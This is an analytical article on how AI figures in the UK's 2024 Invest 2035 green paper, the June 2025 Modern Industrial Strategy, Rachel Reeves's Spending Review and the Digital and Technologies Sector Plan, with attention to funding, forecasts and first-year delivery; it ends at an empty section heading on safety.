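# Rachel Reeves and the treatment of AI in the UK's 2025 Modern Industrial Strategy

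## The October 2024 green paper and the choice of eight sectors

The UK's Modern Industrial Strategy is a ten-year government plan to raise business investment in eight sectors of the economy. In October 2024, ministers consulted on the UK government's *Invest 2035* (2024), a green paper, which is a document that sets out proposals before a government settles its policy. They published the final strategy in June 2025.

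Rachel Reeves and Jonathan Reynolds signed the forewords to both documents. Reeves was Chancellor of the Exchequer from July 2024 until 20 July 2026 and headed the Treasury, which sets taxes and divides public money between departments. Reynolds was Secretary of State for Business and Trade when the documents came out. His department handles business policy, trade and inward investment, and its officials produced the green paper. A third minister led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI policy and also oversees research funding and digital infrastructure. Reeves therefore had authority over the money for AI programmes but not over their content.

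Her signature still mattered, because earlier industrial strategies had suffered from a lack of Treasury support. The Productivity Institute's *An end to the policy merry-go-round* contrasts the joint sign-off in 2024 with an earlier strategy that never won the Treasury's support. Wilkes is more cautious in *Invest 2035*, a commentary for the Institute for Government think tank that shares the green paper's title. He thinks the Chancellor's name on the foreword "cannot hurt", but that it does not rule out later Treasury neglect or hostility.

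### Securonomics

Reeves had argued for a more active state while in opposition, an approach she called "securonomics". In *Securonomics*, a speech at the Peterson Institute in Washington in May 2023, she blamed Britain's weak growth on governments mistakenly assuming that their main economic task was to keep out of the way of private enterprise, and that a few cities and a few successful industries could support the whole country. She argued that the shortages of the pandemic and the energy shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown that a country which buys only from the cheapest supplier is badly exposed in a crisis.

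Reeves made the argument more specific in March 2024, in the *Rachel Reeves Mais Lecture 2024* at Bayes Business School in London. She said industrial policy had to be selective because a country of Britain's size "cannot excel at everything". In her view, government should work with business to find activities in which Britain had, or could develop, a comparative advantage, meaning that it did them relatively well by international standards. A market failure or other barrier also had to be holding back investment in them.

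She added that industrial policy should extend beyond the most productive firms, because even the most dynamic industries depend on what she called the "everyday economy" of shops, care, transport and utilities, which employs many people, often on low and insecure pay. She said generative AI could bring "revolutionary improvements" to people's lives, but also threatened "profound disruption to labour markets" and to the distribution of income.

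### Invest 2035

Reeves and Reynolds launched the green paper on 14 October 2024, the day of the government's International Investment Summit. Dunton (2024) reported in *HM Treasury and DBT unveil industrial strategy green paper* that the summit showcased £63 billion of recently secured investment, including money for data centres.

The green paper begins its diagnosis with productivity, the value an hour of work produces. Productivity growth had slowed over the previous decade and a half, apparently by more in Britain than in many other advanced economies, and average real wages in July 2024 were only 0.5% above their December 2007 level. The UK government blamed much of this on low investment. Britain had routinely ranked in the bottom 10% of OECD countries for overall investment intensity, and around 40% of firms invested nothing in any given year. Large cities outside London also produced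 less than their size would suggest, and workers and capital were moving more slowly from weak firms to strong ones. New technology spread slowly too. Britain came fifth of 133 countries in a 2024 global innovation index but only 31st for knowledge absorption.

Frequent changes of policy had made matters worse. Britain had seen around ten industrial strategies, growth plans or similar since 2011, so a firm planning a factory or laboratory had little reason to rely on any of them. Reeves and Reynolds wrote that they would end this "policy merry-go-round" by creating a statutory Industrial Strategy Council to advise on the strategy, monitor its results and report to both ministers. Legislation would take time, so they set up an interim Industrial Strategy Advisory Council and appointed Clare Barclay, chief executive of Microsoft UK, to chair it.

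In *The UK's Modern Industrial Strategy*, a written statement to Parliament on launch day, Reynolds (2024) cited the chair's experience in technology, innovation and AI. Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI services, so the chair of the body that was to inform the strategy ran a business with a direct interest in how fast British organisations adopt AI.

### How the government chose the sectors

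The eight sectors are financial services, professional and business services, creative industries, life sciences, digital and technologies, advanced manufacturing, clean energy industries, and defence.

Officials began with the Standard Industrial Classification, which statisticians use to sort firms by activity. They worked mainly at its two-digit level, which separates pharmaceutical manufacturing from food manufacturing. They then compared these subsectors on the size and growth rate of their output, their productivity, and how well the UK performed, or could perform, against other countries.

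These data work badly for young industries. Statisticians seldom update the codes, so a new technology may have no code of its own. Past figures also favour established industries. Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what a sector produces minus the value of the goods and services it uses up. It can be negative for a sector full of start-ups, because the firms' costs exceed their revenues. Officials therefore relied more on academic research, market intelligence and industry reports for emerging technologies, which the government took to include AI. They considered forecast growth, the technology's future importance and Britain's standing in it.

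In the last step, the government grouped the promising subsectors into the eight sectors. It acknowledged that the method mixed evidence with judgement and described the list of subsectors as indicative. The green paper contains no scores, weights or cut-offs, so an outsider cannot repeat the exercise or see which sectors narrowly missed selection.

In the Mais Lecture, Reeves had treated a national strength and a removable barrier to growth as joint conditions. In October 2024 the government systematically applied only the first. Officials would not ask whether policy could remove a barrier until they chose subsectors within the eight sectors.

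### Past growth as a guide to policy

Reeves and Reynolds supported the choice with one statistic. They wrote that a third of "our highest productivity industries" had generated nearly two thirds of the economy's productivity growth over 25 years. This loosely describes a calculation that ranks all industries by productivity in 1997 and finds that the top 30% accounted for roughly 60% of productivity growth up to 2022. Reynolds used the 30% and 60% figures in his statement to Parliament.

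The calculation ranks industries at the start of the period, which avoids the bias of picking the fastest growers in hindsight. But it leaves out real estate, and according to a footnote, telecommunications supplied a disproportionate share of the group's growth.

The 30% is also hard to interpret because it is a share of the number of industries, not of the economy. Contributing 60% of productivity growth would be three times those industries' share of national output if they produced a fifth of it, but only slightly more than their share if they produced half. The green paper does not give their share of output or include a table matching the top 30% to the eight sectors, some of which, such as defence and clean energy, cut across the industrial codes.

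A larger difficulty, which better data would not solve, is that past growth does not show how much faster a sector would grow with public support than without it. A government needs to know this to decide where support is worthwhile, and a sector may have grown quickly because its firms needed no help. In *Making sense of Labour's modern industrial strategy*, a policy brief from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, White, Tyler and Warnock (2025) argued that firms in the chosen sectors might already be working close to their potential, in which case public money would add little. They suggested looking at sectors whose firms lag some way behind the best, where support could bring larger gains.

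They also cited research by Coyle and Mei, who found that Britain's productivity slowdown came largely from slower growth within sectors and little from shifts between them. On that evidence, favouring some sectors over others does not address the main cause. The government similarly argued that overall growth had slowed because the strongest sectors had slowed, but it concluded that reviving those sectors would do the most good.

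The green paper makes a better argument for targeting elsewhere. Private investors may hold back from new, capital-intensive industries because the uncertainty is too great. Some projects need several companies to invest at the same time, and some research benefits firms that did not pay for it. These are reasons to think that policy could work, but the UK government gave them in general terms and did not show which applied to which of the eight sectors. The productivity record has a narrower use. Few industries moved from below-average to above-average productivity between 1997 and 2022, so it is sensible to expect today's strong industries to stay strong, and an improvement in them could matter a good deal. The record does not show whether policy can produce that improvement.

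### AI in the green paper

AI plays a small part in Invest 2035. The term does not appear in the foreword that Reeves and Reynolds signed, or in the executive summary. It is most prominent in the description of the digital and technologies sector, where the UK government wrote that digital industries, and increasingly AI and other technologies, had transformed the economy, and that the economy would be "radically different again" in another ten years.

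The government planned to back a range of technologies and did not rank AI above the rest. It would divide its support between small, unproven firms and large, established ones. The supporting figures cover the UK technology industry as a whole, which was worth more than $1 trillion. Only the United States and China had also reached that level.

Other passages treat AI as something for the rest of the economy to use. The government expected AI to contribute to new treatments in life sciences and to new military capabilities, and reported that professional and business services firms saw an opportunity in it. These uses relate to the green paper's diagnosis of slow technology adoption. Among businesses that handled digitised data, 21% analysed it to generate new insights, and only 2% used it for AI or automated decision-making.

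The government also described additional data centre capacity as essential to AI adoption, but its own evidence on energy suggested that this capacity would be expensive. Very large electricity users in Britain paid £228 per megawatt-hour in 2023, compared with £108 in France. Companies in the digital and technologies sector had named electricity costs as a barrier to growth.

Ministers were waiting for the AI Opportunities Action Plan to set policy on AI itself. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was leading that work, and the plan appeared in January 2025. The green paper has no AI budget, no target for the AI industry and no discussion of the dangers of advanced systems. The closest it comes to Reeves's earlier warning about jobs is a general remark that government must address the effect of changing technologies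 and demographics on skills and job numbers. This is weak evidence about her own priorities, because another part of government was preparing a separate plan. But AI was not the stated reason for the strategy, or for the choice of sectors, in October 2024.

### Responses and the government's reply

Business groups welcomed the green paper. Make UK, the manufacturers' organisation, had campaigned for an industrial strategy for nearly a decade, and its *Government's industrial strategy green paper* (2024) welcomed the inclusion of advanced manufacturing among the eight sectors. The CBI's *Invest 2035* (2024) reported that CBI members wanted a long-term plan centred on growth.

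Wilkes, who had less at stake, was also favourable. He thought most economists would have picked roughly the same sectors, with defence the only real surprise. He warned against ranking industries by GVA per head, since an industry can score well by using a lot of machinery, outsourcing its labour or charging high prices at home. He believed officials understood this and had treated the measure as a starting point. His main concern was how much work remained. With eight sectors, many more subsectors and at least a dozen ways to intervene, ministers would have to set much sharper priorities.

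The Bennett School brief was harsher on this point. White and colleagues cited an estimate by the think tank Centre for Cities that the eight sectors, generously defined, covered 80% of the country's tradable jobs and output, which means the list excluded very little. The sector definitions also left unclear whether life sciences and defence counted as part of advanced manufacturing, so readers could not work out how much each sector contributed to GDP.

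Critics also disagreed with the government about the purpose of growth, which it had made the primary objective, with net zero, regional growth and economic security as supporting aims. In *The art of strategy*, a response from the Resolution Foundation think tank, Thwaites and Willetts (2024) found the green paper clear on growth and decarbonisation but ambiguous on regions and security. White and colleagues wanted ministers to make the supporting aims the purpose of growth. They argued that building on existing strengths would probably leave the weakest places further behind, and that ministers should admit this if they had accepted it.

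The government responded to the consultation in June 2025, alongside the final strategy. The Department for Business and Trade's *Technical Annex* (2025) reports that the consultation drew more than 27,000 online answers to its 36 questions, an average of about 750 per question. Respondents commonly named AI as a priority, along with clean energy, advanced manufacturing, and digital and data. The department cautioned that the findings were illustrative and did not represent the population or any sector.

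The 2025 strategy kept all eight sectors, by then known as the IS-8. It also redefined some of them and narrowed its focus to a smaller set of "frontier industries" within the eight, which partly addressed the complaints about vagueness and breadth. The Department for Business and Trade's *Invest 2035* (2024) consultation page shows that officials added a separate summary report on 8 May 2026, almost a year after the strategy was published.

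## The June 2025 strategy and its economic case for AI

Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared on 13 January 2025, and the UK government (2025) agreed the same day to take forward all 50 recommendations. It announced AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get easier planning and better access to power, and said technology firms had committed £14 billion and 13,250 jobs. Prime Minister Keir Starmer, not Reeves, launched the plan. Starmer (2025) began *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* with the story of a prison officer whose doctors had used AI to find a blood clot after a stroke, and called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation".

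Reeves discussed AI on 29 January in a speech on growth at a Siemens Healthineers site in Oxfordshire. In *Chancellor vows to go further and faster to kickstart economic growth*, Reeves (2025) placed Britain at the forefront of "some of the most exciting developments in the world". Her examples were AI and life sciences, and the first company she named was DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory in London.

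Reeves mainly argued that businesses drive growth and that government should remove the barriers in their way. Most of what she said about AI concerned those barriers. The government had opened the planning system to "data centres driving the AI revolution", and its new Regulatory Innovation Office would start with four fields, including AI. A Growth Zone at Culham in Oxfordshire would speed up planning approvals for more data centres. Reeves called the wider plan for the Oxford–Cambridge area "the government's modern Industrial Strategy in action", five months before ministers published that strategy. She did not repeat the warning about labour markets from her Mais Lecture ten months earlier.

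### The Spending Review

In June 2025 Reeves completed the Spending Review, the Treasury-led process that sets departments' budgets for several years. It is the work from this period most clearly attributable to her.

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) provides £22.6 billion a year for research and development by 2029-30, "in support of" the forthcoming industrial strategy. Reynolds's department later gave the total as £86 billion and the 2025/26 budget as £20.4 billion. Annual spending rises by about 11% over four years. If these are cash figures, as budgets usually are, and prices rise by 2% a year, the real increase over the four years is only about 2%.

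Ministers described the £86 billion as "targeted towards the IS-8", the strategy's eight sectors, which overstates how far they can direct it. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the government said that UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency, would invest over £14 billion in curiosity-driven research and £8 billion in government priorities. Curiosity-driven research may well help the eight sectors, but funders do not select it for that purpose.

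Reeves also enlarged the British Business Bank, which is state-owned and helps smaller companies raise money. Its capacity would rise to £25.6 billion, with an additional £4 billion of capital for the eight sectors. Ministers hoped this would attract £12 billion from private investors. They did not say how much of the £4 billion should go to AI companies.

The AI plan itself received less money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, a trade-press report, put the amount at £2 billion, and the law firm Pinsent Masons put it at more than £2 billion. Up to £500 million of this was for a Sovereign AI Unit to build a British stake in AI companies and capabilities. The plan also paid for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the public supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use. Another £240 million went to the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced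 AI and develops and tests ways to reduce its risks.

These sums overlap. The £22.6 billion is the final year's share of the £86 billion, and ministers listed the supercomputer expansion among their R&D measures, so some of the AI money probably falls within the £86 billion too.

Mind the Product's *UK Government earmarks £2 billion for AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Reeves telling Parliament that "homegrown AI" could "solve diverse and daunting challenges" and offered "good jobs and investment". She funded the plan, but City AM's *Spending Review* reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, would oversee it.

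Reeves also wanted AI to make government cheaper. Mind the Product reported that she linked AI to £14 billion of efficiency savings by 2028/9, through automating administrative work in the health service and two large departments. HM Treasury described almost £14 billion a year as the combined result of departments' efficiency targets, so AI is only one way to reach it. The Treasury also promised a "step change" in digital and AI investment across public services, with an extra £1.2 billion for cross-departmental digital work.

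### AI in the foreword

Reynolds announced the finished strategy in the House of Commons on 23 June 2025. His Department for Business and Trade (2025) published it, with a foreword signed by Starmer, Reeves and Reynolds. The government reissued the text that November. govdiff's *Industrial Strategy* (2025), a record of changes to an official web page, lists only minor amendments for formatting, factual accuracy and image quality.

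The green paper's foreword did not mention AI. In 2025 Starmer, Reeves and Reynolds included it in their first paragraph, writing that advances in life sciences, clean energy and AI were "profoundly reshaping our economy". They thought these advances could greatly raise productivity. The sentence makes no specific commitment, but it helps to explain why the three ministers wanted a more active state, one willing to "take punts in pursuit of growth and productivity".

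Reeves signed no other passage on AI in the strategy. The bolder claims are in the introduction and later chapters, which the government issued collectively. She shared responsibility for them as a senior minister, but the wording is not necessarily hers. In her statement for the launch, which Zawya reproduced in *UK government's new Industrial Strategy set to deepen global collaboration*, she promised "billions of pounds for investment and cutting-edge tech", lower energy costs and better skills, but did not name AI.

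### Steam, "makers" and transformative AI

In the introduction, the government described AI, like steam and electricity, as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use. It predicted that the "superstar firms of 2035" would use AI as earlier leaders had used steam or electricity. Ministers wanted more such firms in Britain because they believed that these firms' success spills over to the wider economy.

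The comparison with electricity is mainly an argument for using AI, since a factory could profit from electricity without generating it. On this reasoning, the slow adoption described in the green paper is a serious problem. Only 18% of UK businesses had adopted AI, and the country's small and medium-sized firms were among the least likely in the G7 to take up new technology. Reynolds's department promised an AI adoption fund, without stating its size, and a partnership with technology companies to train 7.5 million workers in essential AI skills by 2030. The department set no target for the share of businesses using AI.

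The government also wanted Britain to produce AI. It said the country should be "an AI maker rather than an AI taker", with a stake across the "AI value chain", which runs from chips and data centres through models to finished products. Its most direct commitment to this goal was the Sovereign AI Unit, which was meant to "maximise the UK's stake in frontier AI", the most capable models at a given time. Officials planned to judge the unit by the investment it attracted, the start-ups it supported, its partnerships with later-stage companies and Britain's position in AI research rankings, but they attached no numbers to these measures.

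They also did not define a "maker". DeepMind carries out research in London for an American owner. Vantage Data Centers, an American company, had committed £12 billion to expanding in Britain, which ministers listed in the strategy as a successful investment deal. Both companies help to make Britain a maker if what matters is where the work is done, but they are signs of dependence if what matters is ownership and control.

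A government concerned with location would concentrate on planning, power and visas. One concerned with ownership would need to buy shares in companies or help them stay British as they grew, and £500 million, about 4% of Vantage's commitment alone, is a modest sum for that. The strategy contains measures of both kinds, and without a definition ministers could claim success under very different outcomes.

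The government had recorded high electricity prices in the green paper, and these are a particular difficulty for a country that wants to be an AI maker. From 2027 a new scheme would cut electricity costs by about £35 to £40 per megawatt-hour, but ministers designed it for manufacturers. They offered data centres a faster planning process and, in AI Growth Zones, help with access to energy. These measures could shorten the wait for electricity without making it cheaper.

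In its most far-reaching claim, a single short sentence, the government wrote that it was "preparing for the prospect of transformative AI" and that business must do the same. The term appears nowhere else in the document. Researchers generally use it for AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ministers did not say whether they meant this or something milder, when they expected it, or how they were preparing. They warned that existing businesses in the eight sectors "must evolve to thrive". A law firm or carmaker could reasonably take this as a reason to plan for AI, but it would not know how much change to plan for.

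### Safety, security and jobs

The government treated AI safety as a competitive advantage. In its description of the digital and technologies sector, it listed "global leadership on safety and governance" alongside research talent, start-ups and leading companies. Together these gave Britain a starting point for "embracing the opportunities of AI".

Reynolds's department did not commit in the strategy to maintaining that lead. The strategy did not mention the AI Security Institute or discuss serious accidents or AI systems that escape human control, and it attached no safety conditions to public support for AI companies. The closest it came to discussing these risks was a warning that new technologies "in the wrong hands" could disrupt national interests, in a passage on innovation that covers AI and many other fields. The defence pages present AI mostly as something to buy and develop.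 The Ministry of Defence would spend at least 10% of its equipment budget on novel technologies, including drones and AI-enabled systems.

These gaps are less serious because the strategy is only part of the government's AI policy. The £240 million for the AI Security Institute is about 12% of the £2 billion for the AI plan, a substantial share for work on risk. Reeves therefore did more for AI safety through the Spending Review than through the strategy she signed two weeks later.

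Ministers were more specific about the concerns businesses had raised, which included privacy, bias and trust, especially in the use of data and creative content to train AI. Two of the chosen sectors were also in conflict, because AI developers wanted to train on creative works, while writers, musicians and other rights holders wanted to control that use and be paid for it. The government said it wanted to help both sides. It promised an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI training, but did not choose between the options.

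The strategy gave more attention to jobs than to safety, though in scattered passages. The government expected automation and AI to "fundamentally transform the nature of work" and wanted Jobcentres to help people at risk of losing their jobs to automation. It planned to spend £187 million on technology skills, including AI lessons in schools. It described professional and business services as "among the most exposed to automation and AI", citing an article on research by the consultancy Bain & Company. According to the article's title, AI could automate two fifths of the sector's work. Ministers called this both an opportunity and a significant challenge. They responded mainly with training and faster adoption, and did not estimate how many people might need to change jobs.

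In the main text, the government wrote that AI could bring productivity gains of up to £47 billion a year over the next decade. Officials had applied a 1.5% productivity estimate to the economy over ten years and taken an annual average. Their clearest warning about employment is in an endnote, where they cautioned that the gains might not produce matching increases in GDP or employment, "particularly if labour displacement outpaces job creation". In the same chapter, the government cited a separate estimate that AI could raise real GDP by 3% in 2035, but did not explain how the two figures fit together. Such estimates were still uncertain a year later, when Reeves cited an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*.

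### The £152 billion forecast

In the strategy's headline forecast, Reynolds's department wrote that the eight sectors, which make up 32% of the economy, would add an extra £152 billion of GVA a year and create 1.1 million jobs by 2035 if they stayed "on their current trajectory". Officials assumed that the average annual growth rate between 2019 and 2023 would continue, and used the same method for jobs. The forecast therefore does not measure the effect of AI or of the strategy.

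For a projection that starts in 2023, the calculation is:

GVA in 2035 = GVA in 2023 × (GVA in 2023 ÷ GVA in 2019)³

The method uses a power of three because the twelve years to 2035 contain three periods as long as 2019 to 2023. A sector that grew by 6% in the original four years would be projected to grow by about 19% by 2035, while one that grew by 4% would be projected to grow by about 12%. Small differences in the starting data therefore have a large effect on the result. The years from 2019 to 2023 were also unusual because they included the pandemic and the energy shock.

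The £152 billion is a baseline projection that assumes recent growth continues. To estimate what the strategy would add, officials would have needed a second projection that included its policies, but the strategy does not contain one. Ministers wrote that the sectors could "go much further" than the baseline, but most of their numerical ambitions concern investment. For example, they wanted annual business investment to rise from £21 billion to £39 billion in advanced manufacturing and from £35 billion to £65 billion in professional and business services. In digital and technologies, they wanted £3 of private R&D for every £1 of public funding. The government did not convert these spending figures into estimates of additional output.

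The projected 1.1 million new jobs are in the strategy's eight sectors, and some of the people who fill them would otherwise work elsewhere. Total UK employment could therefore rise by far less than 1.1 million even if the projection proved correct.

The method also conflicts with the government's claims about AI. Ministers told businesses to prepare for transformative AI, yet their projection assumes that output and employment will grow until 2035 at the same rates as between 2019 and 2023. ChatGPT was only released in November 2022, so generative AI can have had little effect on those rates. If AI proves as important as ministers suggested, output could grow faster than projected while employment grows more slowly or falls, especially in professional services.

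## The digital and technologies plan: AI commitments and first-year results

The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, a separate document for one of the eight sectors that also came out in June 2025, contains most of the detail on AI. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle, not Reeves, signed its foreword. He wanted Britain to be among the "creators and builders of new technology" and wrote that "now is no time for caution". His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), made its Director of AI Opportunities responsible for all five AI measures in the plan.

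The UK government set a goal for Britain to be among the world's three best places to start, fund and expand fast-growing technology companies by 2035. It did not say how it would rank countries. By its own figures, Britain was already third for venture capital investment and for the total value of its technology companies, so on those measures it would meet the goal by keeping its place.

Producing the first trillion-dollar British technology company is a much harder aim. The country's technology companies were worth about $1.2 trillion combined. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, was worth $54.5 billion when it listed its shares in 2023, though its value has since risen significantly.

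The government also wants £3 of private research and development for every £1 of "targeted" public R&D in the sector. To check this, officials would have to decide which public spending counts as targeted and how much of the private spending would have happened anyway. They published no starting ratio. In June 2026, ministers reported on the plan's first year in an update to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), but gave no figure for this aim.

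### AI as a "frontier technology"

AI is one of six "frontier technologies" in the plan, along with advanced connectivity, cyber security, engineering biology, quantum technologies and semiconductors. The government said it had chosen them through "rigorous, cross-government analysis" and consultation with industry and researchers. Its criteria were high growth potential, existing British strength and value to national security. For AI, it cited an index that ranked Britain fourth in the world. As with the eight sectors, it published no scores or list of rejected candidates. It left out technologies covered by its plans for advanced manufacturing, clean energy, defence and life sciences, so the six are not a list of the most important new technologies.

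"Frontier technology" covers the whole field of AI, including customer service assistants and software that summarises legal documents. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models, which only a handful of companies build. The plan's AI case study is Matillion, a Manchester company that uses AI to automate the handling of business data but does not develop frontier AI.

### How large is the AI sector?

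DSIT estimated the digital and technologies sector's GVA at £207 billion in 2023 and forecast that it would grow by £90 billion by 2035, which is 43%, or about 3% a year. Like the strategy's headline forecast, this one simply extends the growth rate from 2019 to 2023.

AI firms produced £5.8 billion of GVA in 2023, equivalent to about 3% of the sector's total. Doubling their output would provide about 6% of the extra £90 billion forecast. To provide all of it, they would have to grow to more than 16 times their 2023 size, or by about 26% a year for twelve years. On these figures, the forecast depends mostly on ordinary software, telecoms and IT services.

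The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put the gross value added (GVA) of AI companies at £11.8 billion, about twice the earlier figure. The number of AI companies had risen by 85% in two years, to more than 5,800.

These comparisons are rough because officials measured AI with a list of companies but measured the whole sector with industrial codes, which included book publishers, cinemas and television broadcasters. DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* (2026) replaced the codes with a list of 107,082 companies. Using that list, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector* (2026) put the sector's GVA at £158 billion in 2024 and its workforce at 1.33 million, about half the earlier figure of 2.6 million.

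The sector appears to have shrunk by a quarter in a year because officials changed what they were counting. They warned against using the new statistics to assess progress, but ministers included the £158 billion figure among the measures of progress in their June 2026 update. The £90 billion forecast uses the old definition, so the new figures cannot be used to test it.

### The PwC estimate

The UK government also wrote that emerging technologies could add "up to 8.4%" to real GDP by 2035. The figure comes from *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK* (2025), which PwC produced for the Government Office for Science. In 2023, under the previous Conservative government, PwC interviewed 504 business executives about their investment plans, estimated how quickly firms would adopt each technology, and used an economic model to work out the effect on GDP.

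"Up to" is misleading because 8.4% is PwC's central estimate, within a range of 2.65% to 11.9%. PwC studied 15 technologies, which include medical therapies and virtual reality but not cyber security. Those that match the government's list add up to about 5.4%. AI alone accounts for 2.98%, with a range of 0.75% to 3.88%.

The central estimate assumes that firms carry out the investments they had already planned, so it does not measure what the sector plan would add. PwC's optimistic scenario, in which barriers to adoption disappear and Britain becomes a leader in using these technologies, is closer to what successful policy would achieve. Its estimate for AI is 0.9 percentage points higher than the central one. Even that could be too low, because executives described their plans in 2023, before the recent rise of AI agents that can carry out long tasks.

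### What the government had delivered by June 2026

Ministers often described planned spending as if it had already happened. In the update, the government wrote that it had "invested" nearly £4 billion in the six technologies through UK Research and Innovation, but this is a budget that runs to 2029/30. It includes over £1.5 billion for AI. The table lists completed steps separately from promises and forecasts.

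| Programme | Commitment in June 2025 | Completed by June 2026 | Still a pledge or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource | £1 billion; at least 20 times the capacity by 2030 | Isambard-AI supercomputer launched | The 20-fold increase |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | No tender launched | The whole project |
| Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | Three equity investments; over 3 million GPU hours allocated | Most of the fund's investments |
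| AI Growth Zones | Several operating by 2030 | Five zones announced | £28.2 billion of investment; over 15,000 jobs |
| AI training | 7.5 million people by 2030 | Over 1.7 million courses completed | 10 million people by 2030 |
| Business adoption | A new fund of unstated size | Independent plans for five sectors | Over £200 million |
| AI for science | A new programme of unstated size | Strategy published | Up to £137 million |
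| AI and copyright | Report, impact assessment and framework | Report and assessment published | The framework |

Isambard-AI and the three equity investments are the clearest cases of money spent. The training courses come closest to an outcome, because workers have finished them. Most of the other completed steps are documents or announcements, and none of the results shows a gain in productivity or pay.

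In *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, science minister Lord Vallance (2026) wrote that the work was already "paying off". He noted that digital and technology companies had raised £8.3 billion in equity in 2025. The plan came out nearly halfway through that year, and he did not show that it had caused any of the investment.

### Supercomputers

Few of the researchers and start-ups that use the AI Research Resource could afford the thousands of specialised chips needed to train and run large AI models. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest addition to the resource so far, opened in July 2025, a month after the plan appeared. The £225 million investment in it dates from 2023, so it was not a product of the strategy.

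A team led from the University of Manchester has already used the machine to retrain climate models that forecast air pollution, reducing the time this took from days to minutes. The UK government has also announced £36 million for another supercomputer, Zenith, in Cambridge. It did not report its progress towards the 20-fold increase.

Reeves confirmed funding for the Edinburgh supercomputer in the Spending Review, but the project is late. In June 2025 the government planned to start procurement that year and launch the machine in 2027. A year later it had not invited bids, and its new timetable gave no launch date.

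Ministers separately announced £750 million for a "national AI supercomputer", including up to £400 million for chips. Of that, £150 million is an advance commitment to buy new designs from start-ups and British firms. Ministers did not say whether this supercomputer was the Edinburgh project, so adding its funding to Edinburgh's could count the same money twice.

### The Sovereign AI fund

The Sovereign AI Unit launched as an investment fund called Sovereign AI in April 2026. It buys shares in young companies and can offer them faster visas and time on public supercomputers. According to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, it usually invests £1 million to £10 million and offers up to 1 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip).

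In the government's announcement of the fund's launch, Reeves called a thriving domestic AI sector one of her "3 big choices for the economy" and said that supporting "national champions" would help companies start, grow and stay in Britain.

Sovereign AI's first investment was in Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chips work together (Sovereign AI, *Our first investments*, 2026). Callosum supplies AI infrastructure and does not develop frontier models, so the investment fits the unit's original purpose only if a stake in tools that leading developers might use counts as a stake in frontier AI.

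EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reported that the fund had not disclosed the size of its three investments. If each fell within the fund's usual range, they would total between £3 million and £30 million, or at most 6% of the £500 million. Such a small share is not surprising for a fund only two months old. By June 2026, the fund had also allocated 3 million GPU hours to start-ups, equivalent to about 340 GPUs running continuously for a year.

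The fund also has to reconcile commercial and national aims. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reported that one of the fund's main criteria is "the potential to be a huge commercial success", but the most profitable company is not always the one Britain most needs to control. Successful start-ups also usually have to raise far more than £10 million. In 2025, deals involving only British investors provided 12% of the equity in digital and technology companies where officials knew the investors' origin. Deals involving only foreign investors were on average about 12 times as large as those involving only British ones. A small public stake gives taxpayers a share of the profits, but it is unlikely to keep a growing company under British control.

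The government has also softened its target. In 2025 it wanted Britain to have a few national champions "recognised as being at the forefront of global AI development" by 2030. In 2026 it wanted several important companies "on credible paths to global leadership". The government can more easily claim to have met the newer target, and that claim would be harder to disprove.

The fund has continued to invest since the update. Ministers announced in November that the fund had backed Fractile, an AI chip designer (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Fractile had already raised $220 million by June, so it is unclear how much difference the public money made.

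### AI Growth Zones

The government expects companies to provide most of the investment in AI Growth Zones. By June 2026 ministers had announced two zones in Wales and one each in Oxfordshire, the North East and Lanarkshire.

The £28.2 billion is a forecast based on company announcements. It equals the sum of the figures announced for just three zones: £10 billion each for the North East and South Wales, and £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire. That is about £1.9 million of investment for each of the 15,000 expected jobs, so the zones are mainly a way to get computing capacity and not a large source of employment.

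The UK government also said that AI companies had pledged "nearly £100 billion" since it took office. Officials reached this figure by adding up amounts from press releases, and the amounts they listed total £91.8 billion.

Site preparation was due to begin at several zones in 2026, and the government expected several to be operating in 2028. Ministers have already changed the law so that data centre developers can ask for a national planning decision instead of a local one. This could speed up construction outside the zones too.

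### Training, business adoption and science

The government works with companies such as Google, Amazon and BT to offer workers free basic training in AI. After the plan came out, it raised its target from 7.5 million to 10 million people. The 1.7 million completed courses may represent fewer than 1.7 million people, because one person can take several. Even if each course had gone to a different person, the programme would need to train about 1.8 million more people every year until the end of 2030. Course completions also do not measure how well people use AI at work.

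Ministers appointed "AI Champions" to advise on business adoption of AI in the strategy's sectors. The £200 million will fund some of their recommendations and expand BridgeAI, an existing support programme. The government now wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, but its five sets of progress measures for the sector do not include an adoption rate. It has also set up an AI Economics Institute, under the economist Simon Johnson, to study how AI affects jobs and growth.

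In science, the first project aims to speed up the discovery of drugs and treatments. The Sovereign AI Unit had already promised up to £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium that is collecting data on how drugs attach to proteins. Researchers can use the data to train models that predict which molecules might work as medicines. OpenBind plans to collect 20 times as much data as scientists gathered in the previous 50 years.

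### Copyright

The sector plan went a little further than the main strategy. In it, the government promised to deliver a framework for AI and copyright, and to set up expert groups on licensing, transparency and technical standards.

By June 2026 the government had published the promised report and economic impact assessment and chosen areas for further work. It planned a consultation on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance, and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. Neither settles when a developer may train on a copyrighted work or who should be paid, and the main dispute between AI developers and rights holders was still unresolved a year after the plan.

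### Safety, assurance and standards

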